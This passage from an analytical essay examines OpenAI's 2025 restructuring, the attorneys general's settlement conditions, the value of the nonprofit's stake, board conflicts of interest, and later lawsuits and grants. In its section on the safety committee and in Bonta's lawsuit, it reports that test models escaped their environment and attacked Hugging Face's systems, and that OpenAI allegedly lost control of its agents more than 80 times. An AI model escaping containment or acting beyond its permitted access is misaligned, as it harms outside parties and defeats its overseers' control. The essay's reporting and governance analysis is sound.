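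The committee can order safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC must give the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety. The details of its authority are in a September 2024 board resolution, which OpenAI had not published when the campaigners wrote in November 2025. The campaigners also doubt that part-time directors can supervise thousands of employees without their own staff.

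The PBC must publish OpenAI's Charter as the principles it will use to pursue its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this one of the key concessions. It revives the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first. But Not For Private Gain notes that the promise does not legally bind the PBC because it is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

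Other conditions make OpenAI easier to monitor. The PBC must report publicly on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days don't start until the notice contains all the required information. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a proposal at the nonprofit's expense.

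Delaware issued a statement the next day, with largely the same conditions. Jennings had hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to examine the deal. She said her aims included fair financial treatment for the nonprofit and access to OpenAI's technology for the nonprofit's charitable work. The California memorandum likewise requires the PBC to supply the nonprofit with reasonable staff, research and models free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

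### What the nonprofit can still give up

The memorandum does not make the nonprofit's control permanent. The nonprofit keeps its appointment power and approval rights only while it holds its Class N shares, and the memorandum leaves the decision to give up those shares "in the control of the NFP Board", the nonprofit's board. In 2030, for example, that board could decide that the nonprofit would do more good as a pure grant-making foundation and sell the shares.

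It would presumably have to notify the attorney general first, since giving up the shares would change who controls the PBC. But the memorandum gives him no veto, so if he objected, he would have 21 days to persuade a court to stop the sale. The memorandum preserves all his existing powers, so he could argue that the directors were breaching their duty to the mission. The directors could reply that he had agreed in writing that the decision was theirs.

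This is still better than the position of Kentucky's attorney general in 1993, who could sue only after the state's Blue Cross plan had merged, but it is weaker than a conversion statute under which a deal cannot proceed without approval. Later changes might escape even the notice requirement, because the nonprofit must give notice before it consents to something, and without the Class N shares the PBC would no longer need its consent.

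The memorandum also sets no penalty for a breach, such as a fine or a transfer of shares or money to another charity. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose jurisdiction OpenAI accepted, and a judge could order OpenAI to comply. The lack of a penalty matters most for decisions a court cannot reverse. If the PBC released a model against the committee's orders, an injunction a month later would not undo any harm already done.

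Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete, so he could presumably object again if it turned out to be false. But by then investors would have held and traded their shares for years, and a judge would be as reluctant to unwind the deal as to separate two merged insurers.

The memorandum is stronger in one respect than HCA's contract in North Carolina. HCA's promises to Mission Hospital expire after ten years, while the memorandum lasts until OpenAI and the attorney general agree in writing to end it. But the attorney general is an elected official, and ending the memorandum requires neither a hearing nor a judge's approval, so a later attorney general who thought the conditions unnecessary could agree to drop them.

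Shareholders also have some power over the PBC's board. According to Not For Private Gain's reading of the certificate of incorporation, they can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When OpenAI wrote to Bonta in May, it stressed the nonprofit's power to remove directors at any time and did not mention a similar power for shareholders.

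At the closing, the nonprofit held 26 per cent of the PBC, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. The other shareholders' power to remove directors is a small threat to the nonprofit for now. If every share has one vote, they would need about 90 per cent of the shares the nonprofit does not hold to remove a director it supported, which they could not reach without Microsoft, and the nonprofit would then appoint the replacement.

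It would grow if new shares diluted the nonprofit's stake. If that stake fell to 10 per cent, about 74 per cent of the other shares would be enough. The PBC does not need the nonprofit's approval to authorise more Class B shares, or to issue them when it buys another company. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI had confidentially filed papers in June 2026 for a possible stock market listing but had not decided on the timing.

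### What was the old claim worth?

Whether the nonprofit gained from the exchange depends mainly on how much OpenAI eventually earns.

As an illustration, under the old terms the nonprofit gets about 2 per cent of the profit OpenAI pays out until investors and employees have all reached their caps, and every dollar after that. Under the new terms, it gets 26 per cent of all the profit OpenAI ever pays out. This comparison ignores the warrant, taxes, dilution and the years investors have to wait.

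The table uses the $261 billion from the 2023 terms as one value of K. The true K was probably higher by 2025, because Microsoft's latest cap was still growing and OpenAI had taken on new investors. The table therefore also uses $1 trillion.

| Total paid out (V) | Old claim, K = $261 billion | Old claim, K = $1 trillion | 26 per cent stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion | $52 billion |
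| $500 billion | $239 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new stake is worth many times more than the old claim if OpenAI is moderately successful, but the old claim is worth about three times as much as the new stake, or more, if OpenAI is extremely successful. The two are equal when V = K/0.74, which is about $350 billion with the lower K and $1.35 trillion with the higher one.

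The company's valuation of $500 billion in October 2025 averages over many possible futures, so we can't use it to choose a row. Suppose investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion because they saw a one in ten chance that it would pay out $5 trillion and otherwise expected nothing. With K at $1 trillion, the old claim would be worth a tenth of $4 trillion, or $400 billion. The new stake would be worth $130 billion. But if OpenAI were certain to pay out $500 billion, the old claim would be worth only $10 billion. The more OpenAI's value depends on a small chance of enormous profits, the worse the exchange was for the charity.

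OpenAI would reply that the caps reduced the chance of success by putting off investors. In this example, removing them would have to raise the chance of the $5 trillion outcome from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent for the nonprofit to break even. A change in share structure seems unlikely to have such a large effect, though it might if OpenAI would otherwise have run out of money.

Obsolete describes a more extreme case, using the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of AGI's potential value and assumptions about OpenAI's share to arrive at a value of $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1 per cent of this and the nonprofit most of it. A 26 per cent stake would be worth about $8 trillion. Such estimates are very speculative, but OpenAI justified the caps in 2019 by pointing to such outcomes.

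The exchange also removed the cap on insiders' gains by giving employees ordinary shares. Previously, an employee who had reached his cap would have received nothing from further profits. Of each dollar that would have gone to the nonprofit once everyone had reached their caps, 74 cents would now go to other shareholders. Brockman, with a stake of about 3.5 per cent, would receive three or four cents of that dollar.

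### The warrant

The warrant is supposed to compensate the nonprofit if the PBC does extremely well. OpenAI says that the nonprofit will receive "significant additional equity" if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6 per cent a year. The nonprofit gets more shares the further the price ends above that target.

Suppose a share cost $100 at the start and the target is $1,000. If the price is $1,500 after 15 years, an ordinary warrant on one share would be worth $500, or a third of a share. If the price is $990, it would be worth nothing. The value of the whole warrant also depends on how many shares it covers, which OpenAI had not disclosed when the deal closed.

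The Information, a technology news site, reported that the nonprofit could receive shares worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" under the warrant if OpenAI were valued at $5 trillion. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description, since $5 trillion is only ten times the 2025 valuation and an ordinary warrant would just be starting to pay. Even if the warrant were worth $900 billion at that valuation, the nonprofit's total in the table would rise to $2.2 trillion, well short of the old claim.

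The other figure comes from a tax filing that The New York Times obtained. According to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025. Those rights are apparently the warrant, which would then have made up about a sixth of the Foundation's holdings.

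Not For Private Gain warns that rewarding the nonprofit for tenfold growth gives it a reason to prefer speed, which could influence the Safety and Security Committee. The concern is reasonable, but the nonprofit's old claim on profits above the caps gave it a stronger incentive to do so.

### Did the attorneys general succeed?

Defenders of the settlement can argue that it left the nonprofit better off than the plan OpenAI first announced. The nonprofit would have lost control under that plan, but it kept the power to choose the PBC's directors and to stop unsafe releases. Its stake rose from a reported $30 billion to $130 billion, partly because OpenAI's valuation rose and partly because the nonprofit received a larger percentage of the company. The Office of Senator Chris Coons (2025) welcomed a solution that keeps a nonprofit in control while leaving the company free to compete.

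Some critics partly agree. Not For Private Gain still considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's mission, but calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal. The campaigners also think state oversight could become more active in practice, because the attorneys general now have regular meetings and specific promises to check. Todor Markov, another former employee, told Obsolete that the result was better than he expected.

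In the terms of the earlier model, officials did police this conversion, but they had unusual advantages. The transaction was public and enormous, former employees supplied legal arguments, and a billionaire was suing over the same issues. An ordinary nonprofit that restructured in the same way might not receive a year-long review by two states and an investment bank.

The opposite view is that the charity sold its claim too cheaply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put this most strongly in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, arguing that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and was giving up much of its control too. According to Obsolete, he thought control alone entitled the nonprofit to 20 to 40 per cent of the PBC, before counting any profits above the caps.

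Buyers pay extra for control, but the nonprofit kept some of it, so adding the full price of control to what the nonprofit was owed counts some of it twice. The objection about the caps is harder to answer. The illustration suggests that the exchange was bad unless very large profits were unlikely or the caps were seriously holding OpenAI back. The attorneys general may have had projections that settled this. The memorandum gives no valuation and says only that Bonta relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit.

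The settlement also reverses the pattern of the 1990s, when officials mostly fought over the price and let nonprofits give up control. Bonta and Jennings won most clearly on control and safety, and accepted the end of the caps on investors' returns.

Public Citizen thinks the attorneys general did not win much on control either. Its co-president Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 was arguably such an attempt, but it failed, and that failure supports Weissman's conclusion better than the evidence he gave.

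Politics may have influenced the bargain. OpenAI executives had reportedly told The Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if the state blocked its plans, though Altman later said he assured Bonta it would not make that threat. The memorandum opens with OpenAI's jobs and tax revenue, and its first condition keeps both headquarters in the state. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists this among the concessions Bonta secured. The condition looks like the local favouritism that Brody criticised, since keeping a headquarters in San Francisco does little for most of humanity.

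Obsolete suggests a version of the December plan that might have served the mission better. The nonprofit could have left OpenAI with about $150 billion and campaigned for binding rules on advanced AI. This is close to Frost's argument for conversion. The recapitalization gave the nonprofit nearly that much wealth but not the independence. Almost all its directors also govern the company, and its wealth is in the company's shares. If the nonprofit supported a new safety law that reduced OpenAI's value by 10 per cent, it would lose about $13 billion.

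## Has the 2025 settlement been kept and enforced?

Both attorneys general promised to keep watching OpenAI after they allowed the recapitalization. Bonta said his office would keep "a close eye" on it, and Jennings said hers was "not shy to go into the courtroom", as Not For Private Gain recorded at the time. By December 2026 Bonta had sued OpenAI and Jennings had served it with a subpoena. But outsiders still have trouble telling whether OpenAI has kept the terms it agreed to in 2025.

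Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed each of the 20 conditions in September 2026. The campaigners judged that OpenAI had met five, and presumed it had met another eight because they saw no public sign of a breach. They thought it had partly met one and might have broken three. The deadlines for two others had not yet passed, and the campaigners could not decide about the last one.

The eight presumptions cover some of the most important terms, including the safety committee's contractual right to approve the PBC's actions and the regular meetings with the attorneys general. OpenAI may be honouring all of them, but outsiders can't easily check and have to trust the attorneys general to do it.

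The PBC's public report on its mission could change that. The first was due in late October 2026. OpenAI had not published it by early September, and it does not seem to have appeared since. If OpenAI has missed the deadline, that is a clear breach, which a court could establish without judging anyone's motives. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to explain what OpenAI counts as a safety decision and how the safety committee has used its powers. But the condition only requires the PBC to show progress towards its mission, so OpenAI could probably satisfy it by describing its products and grants.

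### Two directors out of eleven

The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In July 2026 it appointed two new directors, the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put them on both boards. On 9 September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined only the nonprofit's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. His appointment met the condition nearly seven weeks early.

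Critics gave OpenAI little credit for appointing Christiano. Around the settlement's first anniversary, campaigners who had written to Bonta in May published *OpenAI Report Card*, which calls the appointment a last-minute step that did the bare minimum. They also suspect a public relations move, since OpenAI was then facing an uproar over safety. That suspicion is reasonable, but seven weeks before the deadline is not the last minute, and the condition required one more director. Christiano also brings expertise that the old board had wanted in 2023, when its members deadlocked over adding an AI safety specialist.

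The campaigners' objection to the overlap between the two boards is harder to answer. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board. The other two are Christiano and Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. To remove a PBC director for neglecting the mission, they would need four of those nine to vote with them.

Some of the report card's other claims are inaccurate. The campaigners write that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but they later say the same four closures took place over roughly two years, so some must have come before it. They also write that OpenAI dropped safety from its mission as part of the restructuring. Fortune (2026) traced changes in the mission statements in OpenAI's filings, and the word "safely" did disappear. But by April 2025, before the attorneys general had agreed to anything, OpenAI was already describing its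 purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its founding certificate had never mentioned safety.

The omission of safety from both missions may still matter. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar, told Fortune that it would make it hard to hold either board accountable for safety. The memorandum partly addresses this concern by requiring the PBC's directors to consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety. But a judge would then have to decide what the mission of benefiting humanity requires for a particular test or product.

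### Can the safety committee see what it oversees?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Not For Private Gain lists the rule on safety decisions as potentially broken, mainly because of this incident. It says that on 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the testing but advised that they did not need to stop it.

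A breach would be difficult to prove because the rule governs what directors consider, and employees seem to have made the decisions that led to the attack. If directors never heard about the testing, they can't have put shareholders ahead of the mission when deciding on it, so they could have followed the rule without it protecting anyone. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the Safety and Security Committee knew of the earlier warning signs. It has said that the committee will oversee the company's investigation.

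The best evidence against the critics' view that the committee has power only on paper is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. But the committee existed before the recapitalization, and OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee asked for the delays, so they may not be evidence about the settlement.

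Both requests also concerned finished models awaiting review. Somebody has to bring a scheduled release to the committee, but an internal test can start at any time. Part-time directors will learn of a problem in a test only if an employee tells them or if they have their own staff to look for one.

Not For Private Gain found no public sign of any such staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization, to work on grants and general operations. By September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about staff for safety research, so he may have meant only that the researchers work at the PBC. The description is still odd, because the nonprofit's board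 has a committee that can halt a release.

The memorandum leaves the nonprofit's board to decide what support is reasonable. This is a weaker condition than the one the campaigners describe in their report card, where they write that the Foundation must staff the committee properly. If the board never asks for safety staff, the PBC may not have broken the condition. Most of the nonprofit's board members also sit on the board of the PBC, the company they would be checking.

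OpenAI has not updated its own safety rules to reflect the settlement either. Its Preparedness Framework describes how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI said it would review the framework at least once a year, but in September 2026 the current version dated from April 2025 and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework and slow some training in the meantime.

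In May 2026 OpenAI also published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with a California AI safety law and with European rules. Under the California law, OpenAI can owe up to $1 million for each failure to follow that document, a trivial sum for a company worth $852 billion. The memorandum sets no penalty. The framework mostly covers models already in outside use, but the July incident involved models OpenAI had not released.

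### Directors with a stake in OpenAI's partners

The memorandum lets the PBC's board decide which directors count towards its independent majority. If independence only means not working for OpenAI, every director except Altman qualifies. Not For Private Gain counted six Foundation directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, out of the ten who served before Christiano joined.

| Director | Outside interest | Connection with OpenAI |
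|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investor in Helion Energy, Retro Biosciences and others | Partners and suppliers |
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra | Builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Major customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Global Infrastructure Partners | Partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Head of Nubank | Customer |
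| Robin Vince | Head of the bank BNY | Customer |

These ties differ a lot in strength. A large bank probably spends little on AI compared with its other costs, and it can switch suppliers. A company that builds its main product on OpenAI's models depends much more on OpenAI's prices and on how quickly OpenAI releases new models. Taylor runs such a company and would have to vote on whether a safety problem justified delaying a release.

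Altman's interests are the largest. He has said he owns no stake in OpenAI, but a court filing in Musk's case showed that he held more than $2 billion in companies that had dealt with OpenAI. The campaigners count about nine such companies. About $1.7 billion of the total is his stake in Helion, a fusion power developer from which OpenAI has been negotiating to buy electricity.

Altman's lack of OpenAI shares removes one motive to put profit before the mission, but it also removes a reason to protect OpenAI from his other companies. Suppose OpenAI overpays a supplier by $1 billion. An executive who owns 1 per cent of the supplier and no OpenAI shares gains about $10 million. If he also owned 3.5 per cent of OpenAI, roughly Brockman's stake, he would lose about $35 million on those shares and have good reason to bargain harder.

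The dispute has centred on Cerebras Systems, which makes AI chips. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that Cerebras's website lists Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo and the former chief scientist Sutskever as investors. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of labour, philanthropic and civic groups, wrote to Bonta in late May calling this evidence of self-dealing. The coalition wants him to investigate the contract and make OpenAI hand over its documents.

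Only Altman and D'Angelo were OpenAI directors, and their holdings do not show that OpenAI paid too much. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of computing power, and technology investors often own stakes in many companies. The public evidence does not show whether the two men disclosed their interests and stayed out of the decision, or whether the price was fair.

Even a fair price might not remove the conflict. Cerebras was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a $20 billion order makes a young company more valuable even if the customer gets good value. If the order raised a supplier's value by $10 billion, a director who owned 1 per cent of the supplier would gain $100 million. A board that only compares the price with the market will miss that gain.

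The coalition relies on a section of California's Corporations Code that sets out how a nonprofit must approve a deal in which its directors have a material interest. The buyer was presumably OpenAI's for-profit business, so OpenAI could argue that the section does not apply. The strictest self-dealing rules cover the nonprofit's own contracts, but the Foundation's wealth depends on contracts that its company signs. According to the report card, a House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look at Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares.

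### Musk sued too late

Donors generally cannot enforce a charity's promises, so Musk's lawsuit was an unusual test of what a very wealthy private person could achieve. He accused OpenAI and Altman of taking his donations for a nonprofit that would serve humanity and then abandoning that mission for commercial gain. OpenAI replied that it could not have funded advanced AI with donations and that Musk had supported commercial structures while he was involved.

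The jury never ruled on those arguments. In May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, its nine members found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the $150 billion case.

The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI's early statements created a duty that a donor could enforce, and whether OpenAI broke it. It also does not address whether the nonprofit got a fair price in 2025. Even a successful appeal on the deadline would only return the case to the lower court, which would still have to decide those questions. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, so the verdict should not prevent them from raising the same issues.

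Deadlines for suing are a particular problem when an organisation changes step by step. In 2019 OpenAI took on investors, but the nonprofit kept control and the claim on profits above the caps. A donor who sued then would have struggled to show much harm. By the time OpenAI was about to remove the caps, it could point out that it had announced the for-profit arm years earlier. Donors would have a much clearer date on which to object if a nonprofit sold its whole business at once.

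Musk's case still produced more information than any official review has made public, though few donors could pay for a case like it. Without the lawsuit, outsiders would not know the size of Brockman's stake or have Kolter's account of the safety committee. Campaigners began using the evidence before the trial was over.

### What the states have sued over

In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI over allegedly deceptive practices and harm to residents, and 42 attorneys general opened a joint investigation. New York subpoenaed records on advertising, user data and the treatment of children and older people (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the concerns seriously.

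On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the Foundation and the PBC over the July incident. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and of misleading the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

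The two statutes on the complaint's title page concern unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither depends on OpenAI being a charity. Bonta summarises his case in the opening pages without mentioning the memorandum or the directors' duty to the mission. He writes there that AI companies must act safely "like any business". He could have made much the same claims if OpenAI had carried out its December 2024 plan and separated the business from the nonprofit, though he might then have had no reason to name the Foundation.

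He had practical reasons to choose these laws. He would need evidence of what directors considered in private to show that they broke the safety rule, but he can show that OpenAI misled people by comparing its public statements with what happened. He is also asking for civil penalties under the statutes, and the memorandum provides none.

Those penalties would fall partly on the charity, because the Foundation owns a little over a fifth of the PBC. A $1 billion penalty on the company would cost the Foundation more than $200 million. Charity law would let Bonta target the people responsible by asking a court to remove directors who had neglected their duties. That case would be much harder to win, and he might have to explain why his office had accepted a structure in which most directors serve on both boards.

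Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The quarterly meetings under the settlement memorandum were meant to supply "timely information" about the PBC's operations. If the allegation is true, the meetings did not give him the information he needed when something went wrong. No court has tested the allegation, and companies become more guarded once they expect a lawsuit.

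Before Bonta sued, OpenAI disclosed several other safety incidents in September and wrote to California's governor asking for stronger rules, including independent audits and shutdown controls. The campaigners behind the report card respond that OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary.

Delaware acted a little earlier. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that the state's Department of Justice had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. Jennings's office protects both consumers and the beneficiaries of charities, and the subpoena alone does not show which role she is acting in. If she relies on OpenAI's charitable duties or on the conditions she announced in 2025, her case will test whether those conditions can achieve anything that ordinary consumer law cannot.

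### Selling shares to the public

Two months after OpenAI confidentially filed for a share offering, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner.

An offering would not by itself end the nonprofit's control. The Foundation would keep its Class N shares and the powers attached to them, and the PBC would need the Foundation's written approval to create any other shares with voting rights on directors. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm publicly that these powers, and the safety committee's contractual rights, would survive the offering.

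Issuing new shares makes it a little easier for the other shareholders to remove a director the Foundation supports. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If it issued new shares for the whole amount, the Foundation's stake fell from 26 per cent to about 22 per cent, and the other shareholders would now need about 86 per cent of their own votes to remove a director, down from about 90 per cent. If an offering increased the number of shares by another tenth, they would need about 84 per cent.

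The effect on the directors' daily decisions could be larger. Once the shares trade, directors and employees with large holdings will see within minutes how the share price responds to delaying a model for safety reasons. But companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose their directors' business dealings with the company. Cerebras's filing for an offering revealed OpenAI insiders' ties to Cerebras. The public may learn more about conflicts of interest from OpenAI's prospectus than it has from the memorandum.

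EyesOnOpenAI wants Bonta to act before any public offering. In a letter of 6 May, described in the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), it asked him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets, make sure the nonprofit gets what it is owed, and check whether its governance is independent enough. The timing is sensible. Giving the Foundation more shares today would take value from investors who bought into OpenAI knowing that its structure was in dispute. After an offering, it would also take value from pension funds and small savers who had paid the market price.

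The coalition's best legal argument is that OpenAI may have withheld important facts from Bonta, which could release him from his promise not to object. But the coalition would have to identify a fact that mattered to the deal and that his office had not learned in a year and a half of investigation. His investigators may already have known about the evidence that surprised the public at trial. There is no public sign that Bonta has agreed to either request.

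### $167 billion in assets, $41 million in grants

The Foundation's first tax return since the recapitalization gives the clearest evidence on the promise about money. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025 and made about $41 million in grants that year, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held.

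Most of the money was probably the $40.5 million that the Foundation announced for 208 American nonprofits in December 2025, an average of about $195,000 each. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) describes recipients that teach technology skills to young people and support veterans' mental health, among other work. OpenAI reported grants of about $7.6 million in its tax return for 2024.

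The comparison with $167 billion is somewhat unfair to the Foundation, because it had owned the new shares for only two months and shares in an unlisted company are hard to turn into cash. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Foundation pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year. It has also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against risks from AI, though the announcement set no timetable.

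Even $1 billion is only about 0.6 per cent of the Foundation's holdings. A private foundation of that size would have to pay out roughly 5 per cent a year, or more than $8 billion. The law scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that this rule does not apply because the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity. That status also exempts it from the stricter federal rules on insiders' dealings with private foundations.

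OpenAI argues for patience because the Foundation can give more as the company grows, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Growth in the Foundation's stake supports this so far. The stake rose from $130 billion at the recapitalization to about $190 billion after the fundraising in March, an increase of more than a thousand times what the Foundation gave away in 2025. But Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, money spent now on preparing for AGI should do more good than money spent in ten years.

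The Foundation has kept the promise about money, if that promise is read narrowly. A charity holds the wealth, and the critics' complaints about insiders concern the company's contracts, not payments from the Foundation. But the promise was also that the wealth would serve the charity's purpose, and for now nearly all of it is shares in a company that most of the Foundation's directors also govern.

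Value could also leave the Foundation without going directly to an insider. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, an organisation that will help American workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed from their ordinary corporate funds. If the Foundation spends $100 million on something the PBC would otherwise have paid for, the PBC saves that amount, and about $78 million of the benefit goes to its other shareholders. The programme may well be worthwhile either way, so somebody would have to judge whether the PBC would have paid for it on its own.

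A larger sum is at stake in OpenAI's reported proposal that AI companies each give the US government 5 per cent of their shares. At the March valuation, 5 per cent of OpenAI is worth about $43 billion. OpenAI has not clarified where its shares would come from. The Foundation would bear the whole cost if it handed over its own shares, but about $9.5 billion if the PBC issued new ones, with the other shareholders bearing the rest.

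## Which arrangements make such a promise harder to undo?

OpenAI's nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the business. A Danish foundation that owns a company needs official approval for any change to its charter. Comparing the two helps show whether the weakness lies in the nonprofit form or in the rules on leaving it.

### Danish foundations that own companies

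Danish entrepreneurs have often given their company's shares to a foundation and written its charter. The gift is irrevocable, so later generations of the family cannot sell the shares, as Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*. Foundations control about 1,000 active companies in Denmark, which account for 12 per cent of national turnover, according to PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations*. These companies include the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the shipping company Maersk.

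*The Charters of Industrial Foundations* (Thomsen and Degn, 2014) describes the law that took effect in 2015. The board may propose a change to the charter, but the foundation authority must approve it. A change of purpose needs special permission from a department of the Ministry of Justice. The authority also monitors whether the board obeys the law and the charter, though presumably not whether it makes good decisions.

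The law bars the company's executives from chairing the foundation's board or, with an exception for some older charters, appointing its members. A separate code recommends that most of the foundation's directors hold no post in the company. Boards may depart from the code if they explain why, but the authority may question them and perhaps order them to comply, according to HjulmandKaptain's *Recommendations on Professional Foundations Management*. The OpenAI Foundation would fall well short of the recommendation on directors, because its board overlaps so much with the PBC's.

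Even a strict charter can change. Thomsen and Degn compared the charters of 118 foundations in 2010 and 2014. The share that prohibited selling the company fell from 19 to 11 per cent (from about 22 foundations to 13), while the share that expressly allowed a sale rose from 34 to 46 per cent. These changes happened under an earlier law, so they do not show how the current one works, but they suggest that a ban on selling can be far from permanent.

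Ownership has still been very stable. Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish foundations held on to their companies more consistently than other owners did. The companies also survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. The lower turnover might mean that managers had time to carry out long-term plans, or that bad managers kept their jobs. Founders who gave their companies to foundations may also have already built unusually durable ones.

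Danish law is looser than American charity law about who may receive money. In 2014, 38 per cent of the charters let the foundation give money to the founder's family. The limits on exit are therefore a more likely explanation for the stability, since Denmark has no unusually strict rule on profits. This suggests that much of the American problem lies in the rules around the nonprofit form. But the Danish rules may not work as well elsewhere. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of the international evidence, warns that the model needs a climate of good governance, which cannot be taken for granted.

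### The British asset lock

Britain introduced the community interest company (CIC) in 2005 for businesses that serve a community without being charities. A CIC cannot turn itself into an ordinary company. Its "asset lock" stops it from transferring property for less than full value, unless the property goes to a charity or another locked body, or benefits the community directly. If the CIC dissolves, any assets left after it repays its debts and its shareholders' original capital go to another locked body. A regulator must approve any change to its stated objects.

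The asset lock mainly reduces s in the earlier formula, the part of each dollar that insiders keep in a conversion. It protects the promise about money much better than the promise about conduct, because a CIC may still sell its business at full price. Somebody would also have to check that the price was fair.

Most CICs have no shareholders, but those that do may pay out up to 35 per cent of their distributable profits as dividends. Suppose the manager in the earlier example owned all the shares in such a company. Cutting the $100,000 night shift could bring him a dividend of $35,000. If he later spent the other $65,000 on perquisites worth $26,000 to him, he would gain $61,000 in total. That is just above the $60,000 that cheating costs him personally, so he would cut the shift even though the asset lock had worked as intended.

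### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

A stated purpose offers little assurance when the people who adopted it can drop it, as Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, shows. Nevada's business portal, SilverFlume, records in its *Filing History* (2023) that the company was formed on 9 March 2023. It was a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, and its stated aim was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

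xAI ended its status as a public benefit corporation in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites CNBC, which found the change in records filed with Nevada's secretary of state. A year later, Musk's lawyer still described xAI as a public benefit corporation, and Fortune (2025) listed it as one.

Nevada law makes it easy for a company to give up benefit corporation status. The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2013) lets a company do so by deleting one statement from its articles of incorporation. Holders of two-thirds of the votes in each class of shares must agree, but the company does not need a state official's approval. While it keeps the status, only the company itself, its directors, larger shareholders and anyone the company chooses to authorise can sue over the public benefit. They cannot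 win damages from the company for failing to create that benefit.

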